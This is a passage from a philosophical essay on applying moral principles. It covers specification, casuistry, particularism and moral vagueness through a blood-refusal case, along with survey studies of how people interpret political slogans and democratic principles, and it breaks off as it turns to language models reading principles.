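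The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Beauchamp and Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document like Ruth's form. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* reports Richardson's objection that a doctor can follow a directive without respecting the patient's autonomy. The patient may have changed her mind but lost consciousness before she could update the document.

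One could repair the rule by rewriting it as "Respect autonomy by following a patient's advance directive". Anything that satisfies this rule also satisfies the principle, but only because the rule now includes the principle. The surgeon can't know whether following Ruth's form would satisfy the rule unless he already knows whether it would respect her autonomy.

Rival specifications are a further problem. Suppose two members of the hospital's ethics committee propose these:

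- **The written rule.** Respect a patient's autonomy by following her latest written decision until she replaces it.
- **The doubt rule.** Respect a patient's autonomy by withholding life-saving treatment only if she clearly still refuses it.

Both rules add clearly relevant detail about how to respect autonomy. The surgeon withholds blood under the written rule and gives it under the doubt rule. A supporter of either rule could say that the other fails Richardson's first condition, because it sometimes leads doctors to act against what a patient really wants. But the two sides disagree about what respecting a patient's wishes involves when the evidence is mixed, so the condition can't settle their dispute.

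Richardson proposes choosing the specification that fits best with everything else we accept after reflection. He takes this from John Rawls, who thought that we can revise principles in the light of particular judgments and judgments in the light of principles. The written rule fits how we treat wills, which generally stay in force until the person who made them formally revokes them, while the doubt rule fits how we treat consent to surgery, which a patient can withdraw at any moment by saying so. The committee can then discuss whether Ruth's form is more like a will or more like consent, though it may still end up divided.

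Richardson wants a specification to both satisfy the original norm and change its content, and Furlan objects that it can't do both. The objection seems too general. "Share the doses equally per patient" is one way to follow "Share the doses equally", yet it rules out two of the divisions that the shorter instruction allowed.

The objection is stronger when a specification is supposed to remove a conflict. If respect for autonomy requires the surgeon to withhold blood and beneficence requires him to give it, a stricter version of either principle will still conflict with the other. The conflict ends only if one of the new norms no longer applies to Ruth. The doubt rule does this by covering only refusals that patients clearly still hold. But the committee needs a reason to draw the line there, and critics such as Robert Veatch suspect that the committee gets that reason by first ranking or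 weighing the principles.

Beauchamp's own rule about parents shows the same thing. In *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, Beauchamp (2003) concludes that doctors must overrule a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a needed transfusion for a child. His rule tells doctors to respect a parent's refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates the child's rights. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* notes that the "unless" clause looks like the kind of added exception that Richardson excludes. It also objects that a finished rule hides the considerations behind it, so a doctor who knows only the rule may not notice when those considerations have changed.

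Still, specification has an advantage over weighing. Once the committee has adopted a rule, Ruth's surgeon and the surgeon on the next shift will treat similar patients alike, and patients can find out beforehand what their signatures will mean. Beauchamp and Childress use both methods, specifying their principles where they can and weighing them where conflict remains.

### Comparison with settled cases

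Casuists start with cases people already agree on and ask which one a new case most resembles. The encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning gives the example of paid surrogacy. People who find it acceptable may compare it to hiring a babysitter, while people who object may compare it to prostitution.

Ruth can usefully be compared with the applicant in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights case. Ms Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, had registered an advance directive and a lasting power of attorney in 2017, both refusing blood in any situation, even if her life was in danger. Doctors still gave her transfusions during emergency surgery. The court held that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life.

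A casuist has to be careful about what that case settled. In its *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights faulted how the authorities reached their decision, which had left out essential information about the patient's recorded wishes. The ruling is therefore a better precedent for finding out what a patient has written than for following every form regardless of what the sister says. But Beauchamp reaches a similar verdict about the ordinary adult case, holding that a Jehovah's Witness who has freely accepted the religion's authority has a reasonable basis for refusing blood.

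By contrast, imagine a man who signed the same form as Ruth but told a nurse yesterday that he would now accept blood, then collapsed before he could sign a new form. Hardly anyone would withhold blood from him.

Ruth refused explicitly and in writing, as Ms Pindo Mulla did, but has since said something that points the other way, as the man did. However, "no longer sure" is weaker than "I accept", and the surgeon heard it secondhand. On the whole she seems closer to Ms Pindo Mulla, so a casuist would probably withhold blood. Someone who thinks the important similarity is doubt about the patient's present wishes could reasonably place her closer to the man.

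Critics say that most of the reasoning happens in getting from the principle to the verdict. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* examines a case discussed by the casuist Carson Strong, in which parents don't want surgery for a newborn with severe heart defects, severe mental disability and an oesophagus that doesn't reach the stomach. The newborn has a 10 percent chance of surviving the year. Strong compares this case with two others. In one, a baby has the same blockage but only mild disabilities, and doctors should treat it. In the other, a baby is born without most of its brain, and doctors may allow it to die. Strong finds the newborn's case closer to the second. But his reasons are the newborn's poor chance of survival and severe mental disability, and he could have given those without mentioning the other two babies.

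This is a fair criticism of casuistry as a complete method. Comparisons can still help people notice reasons they would have missed, and people who disagree about moral theory often agree about cases. But a feature may not matter equally in every case, and Shelly Kagan calls the assumption that it does the additive fallacy. For example, the sister's report is stronger evidence if she is a devout Witness herself, and weaker if she has spent years trying to persuade Ruth to leave.

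### Exceptions without end

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks that this kind of variation undermines moral principles altogether. Particularists hold that there are no defensible moral principles, or at least that good moral judgment doesn't depend on having any. Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more. Dancy replies that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count against another, or not count at all, a claim called the holism of reasons. For example, there is usually a reason not to lie, but not in liar's poker, where an honest player would spoil the game.

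The encyclopedia's entry on particularism describes the same pattern outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

In the same way, Ruth's signature is normally a reason to withhold blood, but it would be no reason if someone had threatened her. A defender of principles can add that the patient must have signed freely. But she might also have misread the form, or signed it before doctors discovered a treatment she would have welcomed, so the rule needs more clauses. According to the uncodifiability thesis, no finite list of such clauses will be complete. John McDowell, one of its main defenders, thinks that however carefully someone writes a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems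 wrong.

Furlan argues for the thesis by claiming that there may be infinitely many combinations of non-moral facts, and that no finite principle could take account of them all. This can't be enough by itself, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "divisible by two" covers every even number. Furlan also needs to show that the exceptions to moral rules have no common pattern that we could state, which his opponents deny.

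Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if the examples had nothing in common. Furlan replies that there may be a pattern that nobody can state in non-moral terms. Kind acts, for instance, may share no non-moral property that sets them apart, in which case only someone who already understands kindness could extend a list of them.

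This reply allows principles that use moral terms. "Follow a refusal that the patient made freely and still holds" might have very few exceptions, or none. The surgeon would have to judge what counts as "freely" but would at least know what to investigate. The uncodifiability thesis is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to replace that judgment with a checklist.

Holism doesn't rule out principles either. The encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning describes the work of John Horty, who treats reasons as defaults that hold unless something defeats them. One rule could be "If a patient has signed a refusal, follow it", and another "If someone forced her to sign, disregard the first rule". These general rules explain why the signature counts in one case and not in another, as Dancy says.

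Furlan's practical objection is harder to answer. He compares a fully specified morality to the American tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, and points out that each new rule can conflict with the others. He would rather people cultivated judgment about particular cases. A hospital can't rely on judgment alone, because dozens of surgeons may have to treat patients like Ruth, and when she signed the form she needed to know roughly how they would act on it. Even if particularists are right that principles don't make acts right or wrong, people may still need them to make decisions predictable.

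### What principles leave open

In *Universalism in ethics*, the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill (1998) argues that critics have expected the wrong thing from principles, which limit what we may do without picking out a single act. She accepts that principles are abstract but denies that this is a defect. "Tell the truth" doesn't specify what to say to whom, and "Pay your debts" doesn't specify whether to pay in cash. Even very explicit principles leave out many circumstances, so people can always satisfy them in more than one way.

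People also rarely apply just one principle. A review of O'Neill's 2018 book *From Principles to Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her example of someone who has to break bad news. The speaker must be honest, must not destroy the listener's confidence, and must not use so many euphemisms that the listener misses the point. Countless sentences would meet any one of these requirements, but far fewer meet all three.

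Dunn objects that O'Neill says too little about the last step, from a kind of act to a particular one. O'Neill holds that people deciding what to do can only think about kinds of act, since no particular act exists until someone has done it. Dunn thinks that choosing the particular act is the main task of practical judgment. For example, a surgeon who has decided to break bad news gently still has to choose what to say first.

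How much the remaining freedom matters depends on the options that are left. Suppose Ruth's surgeon could do any of six things:

- give her blood and tell her afterwards
- give her blood and hide it from her
- operate without blood, using other fluids
- do the same while a colleague telephones her own doctor to ask about her wishes
- wait for her to wake up
- send her to another hospital two hours away

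Honesty rules out hiding the transfusion. Beneficence rules out waiting and the long journey, both of which would probably kill her. Respect for autonomy favours making the telephone call, since it has no downside. These three principles reduce the six options to two, but the surgeon was already unsure about those two.

"Pay your debts" usually leaves open only choices that nobody cares about, such as whether to pay in cash or by bank transfer. But the options left to Ruth's surgeon differ by 70 percentage points in her chance of survival. So O'Neill is right that abstraction isn't a defect in itself, but it is a serious limitation when the remaining options differ in something as important as a patient's chance of survival.

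"Respect autonomy" could have given the hospital clearer guidance before the accident. Richardson suggests that when principles conflict, people should sometimes try to change the circumstances that cause the conflict. If someone had asked Ruth once a year whether she still refused blood, the surgeon might have had a recent answer in her own words instead of having to guess from what she told her sister.

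## When there is no fact about what a principle requires

Ruth's surgeon didn't know whether she still refused blood, but she could have told him if she had been awake. In other cases nobody could supply the answer. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares two versions of a story about a party leadership election. One night you indicated that you would vote for Mary, and you have since learned that Fred has much better policies. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were on the borderline of being too drunk to make a promise.

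You may be unsure whether you promised to vote for Mary, and so whether "Keep your promises" requires you to. A recording of the conversation could settle this if you have forgotten what was said, but you would learn nothing new from it if you remember everything. It even seems odd to keep wondering whether you promised once you know that there is nothing to find out.

### A small cost, dollar by dollar

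The principle "You must help when the cost to you is small" has clear cases that shade gradually into unclear ones. Suppose you earn an ordinary wage, and a stranger who has lost his wallet needs medicine tonight that only you can buy for him. If the medicine costs $1, the cost to you is clearly small, and if it costs $1,000, it clearly isn't. Yet one extra dollar never seems to turn a small cost into a large one. Anyone who accepts this at every step must conclude, after 999 steps, that $1,000 is a small cost. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox.

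One way to avoid the conclusion is to use precisifications, which are ways of making an unclear expression exact. An admissible precisification of "small" has to respect the clear cases, so it can't count $1,000 as small. It also has to respect the connections between cases, so it can't count $60 as small but not $50. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible precisification, and determinately false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is indeterminate.

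Suppose there are only three admissible precisifications, which count costs as small up to $50, $80 and $120. (We also have to read "when" as "when and only when", or the principle would leave open whether you must help at larger costs.)

| Price of the medicine | Small up to $50 | Small up to $80 | Small up to $120 | "You must help" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | True | True | True | Determinately true |
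| $60 | False | True | True | Indeterminate |
| $100 | False | False | True | Indeterminate |
| $200 | False | False | False | Determinately false |

Some claims about the unclear cases are still determinately true. "If you must help at $100, you must help at $60" is true on all three precisifications. "Either you must help at $60 or you needn't" is also true on all three, although neither half is determinately true.

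The reasoning that led to $1,000 fails because each precisification has a last dollar at which you must help. So it is determinately true that there is a last dollar at which you must help, even though no particular dollar is determinately the last. Many people find this hard to accept. It can also be unclear which precisifications are admissible. If nobody can say whether a cut-off of $45 should be in the table, the border between the determinate and the indeterminate cases is vague too.

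### Three accounts of borderline cases

The table doesn't explain why the case of $60 is unclear. Defining "small", which isn't a moral word, wouldn't settle the case. Even if everyone agreed to use "small" for costs of up to $80, you could still ask whether your duty ended there. An explanation therefore has to cover moral words such as "must" and "permissible" as well. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes three kinds of explanation, which locate the vagueness in our knowledge, our language or the world.

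Epistemicists think a vague word has an exact line that we can't find. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, holds that the line depends on how the whole community uses the word, and that slightly different usage would have put it somewhere else. Even someone who guessed the line correctly wouldn't know where it was, because they could easily have been wrong.

The main argument for a hidden line is that ordinary logic seems to require one. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) describes Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) points out that there must then be some number *n* such that Darryl may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1. Nobody can know what *n* is, so at least one moral truth is unknowable.

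Critics object that a duty nobody can know about can't guide anyone. Hawthorne reports Dougherty's example of a promise to be punctual, which might require you to spend a certain number of cents on a taxi, though it is hard to imagine anyone knowing how many. Cristian Constantinescu adds that a moral reason must be available at least to someone who reasoned as well as possible. Hawthorne replies that these critics would have to give up standard rules of logic, since the argument about Darryl relies only on those rules and obvious facts. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, argues that even theories with nonstandard logics are committed to unknowable boundaries, and sketches a theory of meaning that avoids them.

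Hawthorne's reply is a good defence, but it doesn't favour epistemicism over its rivals. Someone who uses precisifications can accept that there is a last permissible second, because every precisification has one, and still deny that any particular second is determinately the last.

The second account, that our language is unsettled, works well for ordinary words. Schoenfield gives the example of Kidd's Orange Red, an apple that is neither clearly red nor clearly orange. People have never decided whether "red" covers apples like this, which explains why even an apple enthusiast wouldn't worry about the question. Perhaps people have never decided exactly which acts "wrong" covers either.

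But people do agonise over moral questions, and Schoenfield argues that facts about language couldn't relieve their worry. She imagines Cheryl and her partner struggling to decide whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They analyse it all night, find that the word applies to the abortion, and conclude with relief that the abortion is permissible. This seems an absurd way to settle a moral question.

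The objection also applies to Williamson, who thinks usage helps to fix the hidden line. Hawthorne answers that although meaning depends on usage, nobody has a method for calculating meaning from usage, so Cheryl couldn't work out from the folders where the line is. That answers the story as Schoenfield tells it, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks usage is the wrong kind of fact to settle the matter, however much Cheryl knew about it.

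Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, defends the language account differently. Suppose "wrong" refers to whichever property makes it most rational to blame people for acts that have it. A community that applied the word to slightly different acts would still use it to assign blame, so it would be talking about the same thing as we are, and the anthropologist's data would be irrelevant. The word could still be vague if several precise properties, which Sud calls wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on, made blame equally rational. For example, cutting off a bystander's arm to save five people might be wrong₁ but not wrong₂. Sud admits that moral realists, who believe in moral facts, may dislike accepting so many moral properties.

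Schoenfield prefers the third account, on which moral reality itself is unsettled. If so, the $60 case would remain borderline even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She reaches this conclusion by elimination, and only for robust moral realists, who think that moral truths are necessary and don't depend on how anyone thinks or talks. The main objection is that many philosophers find vagueness in the world itself hard to understand or even incoherent. Schoenfield doesn't try to answer them, and she accepts that they could take her argument as a reason to reject robust realism or to deny that morality is vague.

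The argument by elimination also works only if no version of the language account is good. Schoenfield considers theories like Sud's and objects that moral words would then stay vague even in a perfect language, so the vagueness must be in the world. Sud replies with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to electrons and the other to quarks, but nobody has decided which is which. Sentences containing these words could be indeterminate even if the world were perfectly precise. Unsettled language therefore seems to remain an option for robust realists, as long as they can accept all the extra properties.

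### Deciding anyway

Whichever account is right, you still have to vote for Mary or Fred. Williams asks what you should do when you know it is indeterminate what you ought to do, and compares three kinds of answer.

One response to indeterminacy is to treat it as ordinary uncertainty. If there is no fact about whether you made a promise, you weigh the chance that you did as you would any other risk. This approach has trouble with some hard choices. Suppose you can give a bag of goods to a charity for the arts or a charity for the homeless, and there is no fact about how much art is worth a night's shelter. If you were merely uncertain and the two options came out exactly equal, an extra penny for one charity would break the tie. But the penny would leave you just as torn. Williams notes that this is a problem only if ordinary uncertainty comes in exact degrees.

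A second kind of answer changes the theory of truth. Claims about borderline cases might be neither true nor false, both true and false, or true to some degree. If they are neither true nor false, a natural rule is that you may do something unless it is true that it's forbidden. But suppose you have promised to bring a bowerbird something blue, and you have only a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The rule permits either, though you should surely bring the spoon. A theory with degrees of truth does better, because it implies that you should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree, which is the spoon.

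Williams's own proposal, called mind-making, keeps the usual theory of truth. You may do anything that isn't determinately wrong, but you have to make up your mind about the question behind the choice. If you vote for Mary, you judge that words like yours count as a promise, and you commit to treating similar words the same way in future. A critic can't say you acted wrongly without taking a side on a question that has no determinate answer. But you could easily have decided the other way, so you may feel uneasy, and a good person will avoid such choices when a clearly permissible option is available.

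This has a demanding consequence for the stranger's medicine. Buying it is presumably permissible at any price you can afford, so in the borderline cases it is like bringing the spoon. If we measure a claim's truth by the share of precisifications on which it is true, refusing is permissible to degree 1/3 at $60 and 2/3 at $100, while buying is fully permissible at both prices. On the theory with degrees of truth, you should therefore pay up to $120, the highest of the three cut-offs. Mind-making allows you to refuse at $60, but it also implies that a good person would pay.

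### Agreements and conventions

People who decide borderline cases themselves may favour their own interests without noticing. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, suggests that this may be why we often prefer to toss a coin when two people have equal claims. Indeterminacy also leaves other people unsure how to react. If a neighbour's noisy party lasts until 11.30 at night, and this is a borderline case of too late, neither full resentment nor full acceptance seems appropriate.

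An agreement can sometimes remove the indeterminacy. Suppose all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight but no later. They then give up any claim to silence before midnight and take on an obligation to be quiet afterwards, so a noisy party that ends at 11.30 is determinately permissible.

Dougherty argues that a convention can do the same without a meeting. Jones happens to end her party at midnight, Smith copies her the following week, and soon everyone does it. If the neighbours only put up with this, nothing has changed morally. But if they all come to accept it, and everyone knows that they do, they have in effect made the same agreement.

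Such a convention applies only in that community, and it may have no moral force if it is unjust. For instance, members of an oppressed group don't give up their claims by coming to believe that they should defer to their oppressors. A majority also can't give up a minority's claims, but the majority's agreement may be enough if the minority accepts majority rule, or had an easy opportunity to object and didn't take it.

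People can make morality more permissive by agreement only if they give up claims of their own. A walking club could agree that members must pay up to $80 to help one another, or only up to $50. It couldn't release its members from a duty to a stranger, who hasn't agreed to anything. Dougherty's example is abortion at a stage when it is indeterminate whether the fetus is a person. A community can't make this determinately permissible by agreement, because the moral indeterminacy doesn't come from the claims of the people making the agreement. It could only adopt a stricter rule or agree not to punish anyone.

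### Expressivism and questions that inquiry can't settle

Expressivists think that moral sentences express practical attitudes, such as disapproval, and don't primarily describe moral facts. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, explains why this makes vagueness a problem for them. Their explanation of vagueness can't start from unsettled moral facts, because their account of morality starts from a world without moral facts. It also can't start from the idea that "wrong" might refer to any of several sets of acts, because they explain the word by the attitude it expresses. And they usually explain moral error as a failure to believe what we would believe after improving our outlook, which leaves little room to explain vagueness by moral truths that nobody could know.

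Gamester suggests asking instead what it is to *think* that a moral question is indeterminate, and answers that it is to think the non-moral facts don't warrant a verdict either way. Someone who has forgotten what he said to Mary is only missing a fact, but in Darryl's case we may think no further fact about the park or the child would help.

Gamester also proposes conditions for when such a thought is correct:

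- It is **determinately** the case that *p* if and only if, for every reasonable inquirer, *p* is the only stable verdict that inquiry could lead to.
- It is **indeterminate** whether *p* if and only if neither *p* nor its denial is determinately the case.

A verdict is stable if it would survive every further change that the inquirer regards as an improvement, such as learning more facts or becoming more consistent. Suppose one reasonable person would reach a stable verdict that you must pay $60 for the medicine, and another would reach a stable verdict that you needn't. Gamester thinks it would be arbitrary for either to claim that only their own verdict is correct, so the question is indeterminate. It is also indeterminate if no reasonable person would reach a stable verdict. Expressivists can then use precisifications too, counting as admissible only those that give the right verdict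 in every determinate case.

Gamester leaves open who counts as reasonable. If almost everyone does, a great many moral questions may be indeterminate. Gamester replies that we could then use a narrower standard. But excluding people just because they reach the wrong verdict about the $60 assumes an answer to the question.

### From disagreement to "no fact"

When a dispute over a principle lasts a long time, people often conclude that there is no fact about what the principle requires. Some moral realists welcome this conclusion because it lets them explain why well-informed people disagree without giving up moral facts. Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, points out difficulties with this explanation. People who keep arguing usually assume that there is a right answer. And if they knew everything relevant, they would also know that the case was indeterminate,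 so they should agree about that and stop arguing.

Dougherty makes a similar point about Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. Two people who discuss whether he is still a kitten will probably soon agree that he is a borderline case. They don't agree that he is a kitten, but they don't disagree either, since neither says that he is or isn't one. Some realists reply that many apparent moral disagreements are like this. The reply doesn't apply to a dispute in which one person insists that you must pay the $60 and another insists that you needn't.

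Getting from their dispute to the conclusion that there is no fact takes at least these steps:

1. They disagree about whether you must pay.
2. They understand the principle in the same way and agree about the non-moral facts.
3. No improvement in their information or reasoning would bring them together.
4. If even reasonable people could never settle a moral question by inquiry, it has no determinate answer.

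The third step is hard to establish because it concerns what people would think after inquiries they haven't made. The members of Ruth's hospital committee, for example, may disagree now but agree after another month of discussion. Gamester accepts the fourth step, but an epistemicist would reject it because they think a line could exist even if nobody could find it. A robust realist, who thinks moral facts don't depend on what any inquirer would conclude, needs a further reason to accept it.

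"There is no fact" is a third position, and like the other two, it needs an argument. Suppose 500 people say that the principle requires you to pay the $60 and 500 say that it doesn't. This split doesn't show that there is no fact about what the principle requires, because some of them may have been imagining a student with $90 left until the end of the month, and others a dentist.

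## How differently readers take the same slogan or principle

Those 1,000 people may stop disagreeing once they all consider the same person. When people understand the same words differently, Glass calls their apparent disagreement a false controversy and their apparent agreement a false consensus. Either can happen because people attach different meanings to a word or imagine different ways of carrying out the same request, as with the diner and the cook who sent out the filet mignon raw.

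But a disagreement isn't merely verbal just because people read a slogan differently. Suppose Ann rejects "Defund the police" because she thinks it means abolishing the police, while Ben supports it because he thinks it means moving a tenth of the police budget to social services. If Ann would also move that money, they disagree only about the slogan. If she would leave the budget alone, they also disagree about policing, and clarifying the slogan would only show them where they differ.

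### Three slogans and 451 Americans

In September 2024, Glass surveyed 451 Americans, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation, about the hashtag versions of "Believe women", "Defund the police" and "Free Palestine". For each slogan, people said first whether they had seen it, then whether they agreed with the idea it expressed, and then what they thought it meant. They could choose one of Glass's summaries or write their own.

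The moderate summary of "Believe women" was "Take allegations as important evidence, and investigate them." The extreme one was "Take allegations as true, without needing to investigate them." For "Defund the police", the moderate summary was to move money from militarized policing to social services, and the extreme one was to abolish policing and find new, community-based ways to keep order. "Free Palestine" came with a map and three options: an independent Palestine in Gaza and the West Bank alongside Israel, a single region-wide country where Arabs and Jews live together, or a single country for Arabs and not Jews.

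The results leave out people who had never seen the slogan (45 percent of the sample for "Believe women") and the few who wrote their own summary.

| Slogan | People counted | Agreed with it | Moderate reading | Extreme reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe women | 242 | 83% | 76% | 24% |
| Defund the police | 405 | 31% | 63% | 37% |
| Free Palestine | 385 | 63% | 59% two states, 19% one shared state | 22% |

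Most supporters of each slogan chose a moderate reading, and the extreme reading was more common among opponents. Glass concludes that the slogans produce false controversy. They also produce some false consensus, because a minority of supporters chose the extreme reading.

The totals limit how much of the controversy can be false. For "Defund the police", 280 people disagreed with the slogan but only 151 took it to mean abolition, so at least 129 opponents (46 percent) took it to mean only moving money. At least 58 of the 141 opponents of "Free Palestine" likewise chose one of the moderate readings. The responses to "Believe women" show false consensus instead. Only 40 people disagreed with the slogan and 58 chose the extreme reading, so at least 18 supporters thought it meant accepting allegations without investigating them.

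Conservatives were more likely than liberals to choose the extreme reading of all three slogans. Jewish participants were also more likely to choose the extreme reading of "Free Palestine", though only ten were in the sample. There was no detectable difference by gender in how people read "Believe women", or by ethnicity in how they read "Defund the police".

Conservatives were also more likely to reject the slogans, and Glass tested how much of this their readings explain. For "Defund the police", the figure for how strongly conservatism predicts disagreement drops only from 4.11 to 3.96 when the model takes people's readings into account. For "Believe women" it drops from 2.69 to 2.43, and for "Free Palestine" from 2.62 to 2.14. Figures from different models are only roughly comparable, but these suggest that liberals and conservatives would still be far apart if they agreed on what the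 slogans meant.

All three slogans come from progressive movements, so the survey can't show whether conservatives chose the extreme readings because they are conservative or because they oppose the movements. Liberals might choose the extreme reading of "Make America Great Again" just as readily.

The options also simplify what people think. *To ‘Defund’ the Police* (Eaglin, 2021) distinguishes four policy positions behind that phrase. Glass's survey offered two, and had no option for someone who thought the slogan meant cutting the police budget without spending the money elsewhere. It is also unclear whether people reported the meaning they found reasonable or the one they thought most users intended. One participant thought each hashtag had a reasonable interpretation but doubted that most people who used it had that one in mind, and someone with that view could have chosen either summary.

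### Does the reading come first?

Perhaps people reject "Defund the police" because they think it means abolition. Or they may already dislike the movement and choose the reading that justifies their dislike, as Glass suggests. The order of the questions could have encouraged this, since people had to say whether they agreed with the slogan before saying what it meant.

*To eliminate police or redirect police funds?* (Smith, Flick and Michalski, 2024) reports two studies that help with both problems. In the first, 93 Americans defined "defund the police" in their own words. About 87 percent mentioned taking money from the police, 52 percent mentioned spending it on other services, and 23 percent mentioned getting rid of the police or all their funding. One person could mention several of these. About 17 people mentioned only taking money away, the reading that Glass's options left out.

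People who mentioned spending the money elsewhere supported the slogan more, averaging 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.69 for everyone else. People who mentioned getting rid of the police supported it less, averaging 1.48, compared with 2.61 for everyone else.

In the second study, Smith and colleagues supplied the definition themselves. They randomly assigned 494 people to one of two versions of a short text and a recording of about a minute and a half. One version defined the slogan as redirecting money to social programs, and the other as eliminating traditional police forces. Support averaged 2.90 for the first version and 2.14 for the second. The definition did not significantly affect support among strongly conservative participants.

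So a definition can change support for the slogan, at least for a few minutes. But the experiment doesn't show that people normally form their opinions this way. Someone who has just been told that the slogan means eliminating the police may answer a question about the slogan by giving an opinion of that policy. When the researchers asked people for their own view of what the slogan meant, those who had been given the "redirect" definition were also more likely to mention redirecting money, so many readings are probably not very firm.

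People who join the same march under a slogan can want different things. *Defund the police* (Cobbina-Dungy, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2022) reports the interviews with 28 marchers that Glass describes. Twenty supported moving some police money to social services, while four wanted to abolish the police. According to Research Features, a magazine that summarised the study, the abolitionists were among the more experienced protesters. A few marchers mainly wanted the police to give up military equipment, and a few wanted to spend more of the existing police budget on training officers. Most of the 28 were liberals with college degrees, and the sample is too small to show how common each view was in the movement.

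### "Black Power" in Detroit

Aberbach and Walker's *The Meanings of Black Power* reports a much older survey, conducted in Detroit in the autumn of 1967, a few months after a riot there. It found an even sharper split, without suggesting any answers to respondents. The slogan "Black Power" had become prominent only the year before, and Black leaders already disagreed about it. Roy Wilkins of the NAACP, a long-established civil rights organisation, said that it meant "anti-white power" however its users explained it. Martin Luther King worried that it sounded like "racism in reverse", whether or not its users intended that.

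Interviewers asked 461 Black and 394 white residents, "What do the words 'black power' mean to you?" Nearly 39 percent of the white residents said the phrase meant Black people ruling white people, but fewer than 9 percent of the Black residents did. About 42 percent of the Black residents took it to mean a fair share for Black people or Black unity, compared with 11 percent of the white residents.

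Another 22 percent of the Black residents answered "nothing". Aberbach and Walker think this answer usually expressed scorn rather than ignorance. People with little schooling were more likely to say "I don't know", but "nothing" was equally common at every level of education. When the researchers repeated the survey with some of the same people in 1968, almost 90 percent of the Black residents who answered "nothing" also said they disapproved of the slogan.

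Part of this controversy rested on a misunderstanding, because white residents who feared a Black takeover were rejecting something that hardly anyone in the Black sample wanted. Only seven of the Black residents who defined the slogan as domination could have meant it approvingly. But a fairly large share of the white residents who gave the slogan a favourable meaning still said no to a separate question in the 1968 survey about whether they approved of "black power".

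One drawback of an open question is that people can answer with an attitude, such as "Nothing" or "Disaster!", instead of a meaning. Aberbach and Walker sorted the 1967 answers into favourable and unfavourable ones, so their main results partly measure how people felt about the slogan.

Supporters also understood the slogan in different ways. About 20 percent of the Black residents talked about a fair share and 23 percent about unity. One man called Black power "an open door into integration", while others stressed that Black people should stick together, as other groups did. These aims are compatible, and about a fifth of the people who mentioned unity saw it as a way to achieve equality. But the two groups might have disagreed about joining an organisation that admitted only Black members.

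People's backgrounds affected their readings more than their age did. Among Black residents, 67 percent of those born in Michigan who didn't belong to a church gave a favourable reading, compared with 33 percent of church members born in the South. Aberbach and Walker attribute the gap to life in a northern city, which they say wore away the deference that the South had demanded of Black people.

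### Agreeing about democracy in two college towns

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested whether people differ less over a principle when hardly anyone opposes it. They surveyed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each of five general statements, such as "Public officials should be chosen by majority vote" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions."

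The voters then considered ten applications of these principles. No application drew the same answer from 90 percent of the voters in either town. In both towns, the answers to six of the ten questions were closer to an even split than to unanimity, including whether a Communist should be free to make a speech and whether only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor.

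Better-educated voters gave the answers that Prothro and Grigg considered democratic more often than anyone else, but they also disagreed among themselves. In referendums on tax-funded projects, 76 percent of those in Ann Arbor and 82 percent of those in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote.

Prothro and Grigg regard this as a plain inconsistency. Nearly all the voters had agreed that "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy." People who pay no tax are citizens, and a referendum on public spending is about government policy, so by this principle they should have a vote. The argument is valid if the principle has no exceptions. But people often accept a general statement as Ross accepted "Keep your promises", as holding other things equal. A voter could think that citizens should normally have equal influence, but that those who will pay for a project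 have a special claim.

The principle also leaves open the answer to another of the ten questions, whether the American Medical Association has a right to increase doctors' influence by getting them to vote as a bloc. Prothro and Grigg count "yes" as the democratic answer, reasoning that doctors are citizens who should be able to influence policy. Majorities in both towns said no. Some of those respondents may have been applying the same principle, since a well-organised bloc could give doctors more influence than their patients have.

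The ban on Black candidates is harder to defend in this way. Its supporters must have either ignored what they had just agreed to or understood "every citizen" to exclude Black citizens. But their answers may not have predicted what they would do. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents had not tried to stop him.

The wording probably also exaggerated the contrast, because agreeing was the democratic response to all five general statements but to only four of the ten applications. A voter who agreed with everything would therefore have seemed much more democratic on the general statements than on the applications.

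Prothro and Grigg acknowledge that people interpreted the questions differently and that this influenced the results. They were interested in the opinions themselves, so they didn't try to find out how many voters had understood a principle differently, had allowed exceptions to it, or had never thought about what followed from it.

### Language models as readers

Few people would apply one principle a thousand times, but a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can do it in an afternoon. The results also matter to developers, who use written principles to train these models.

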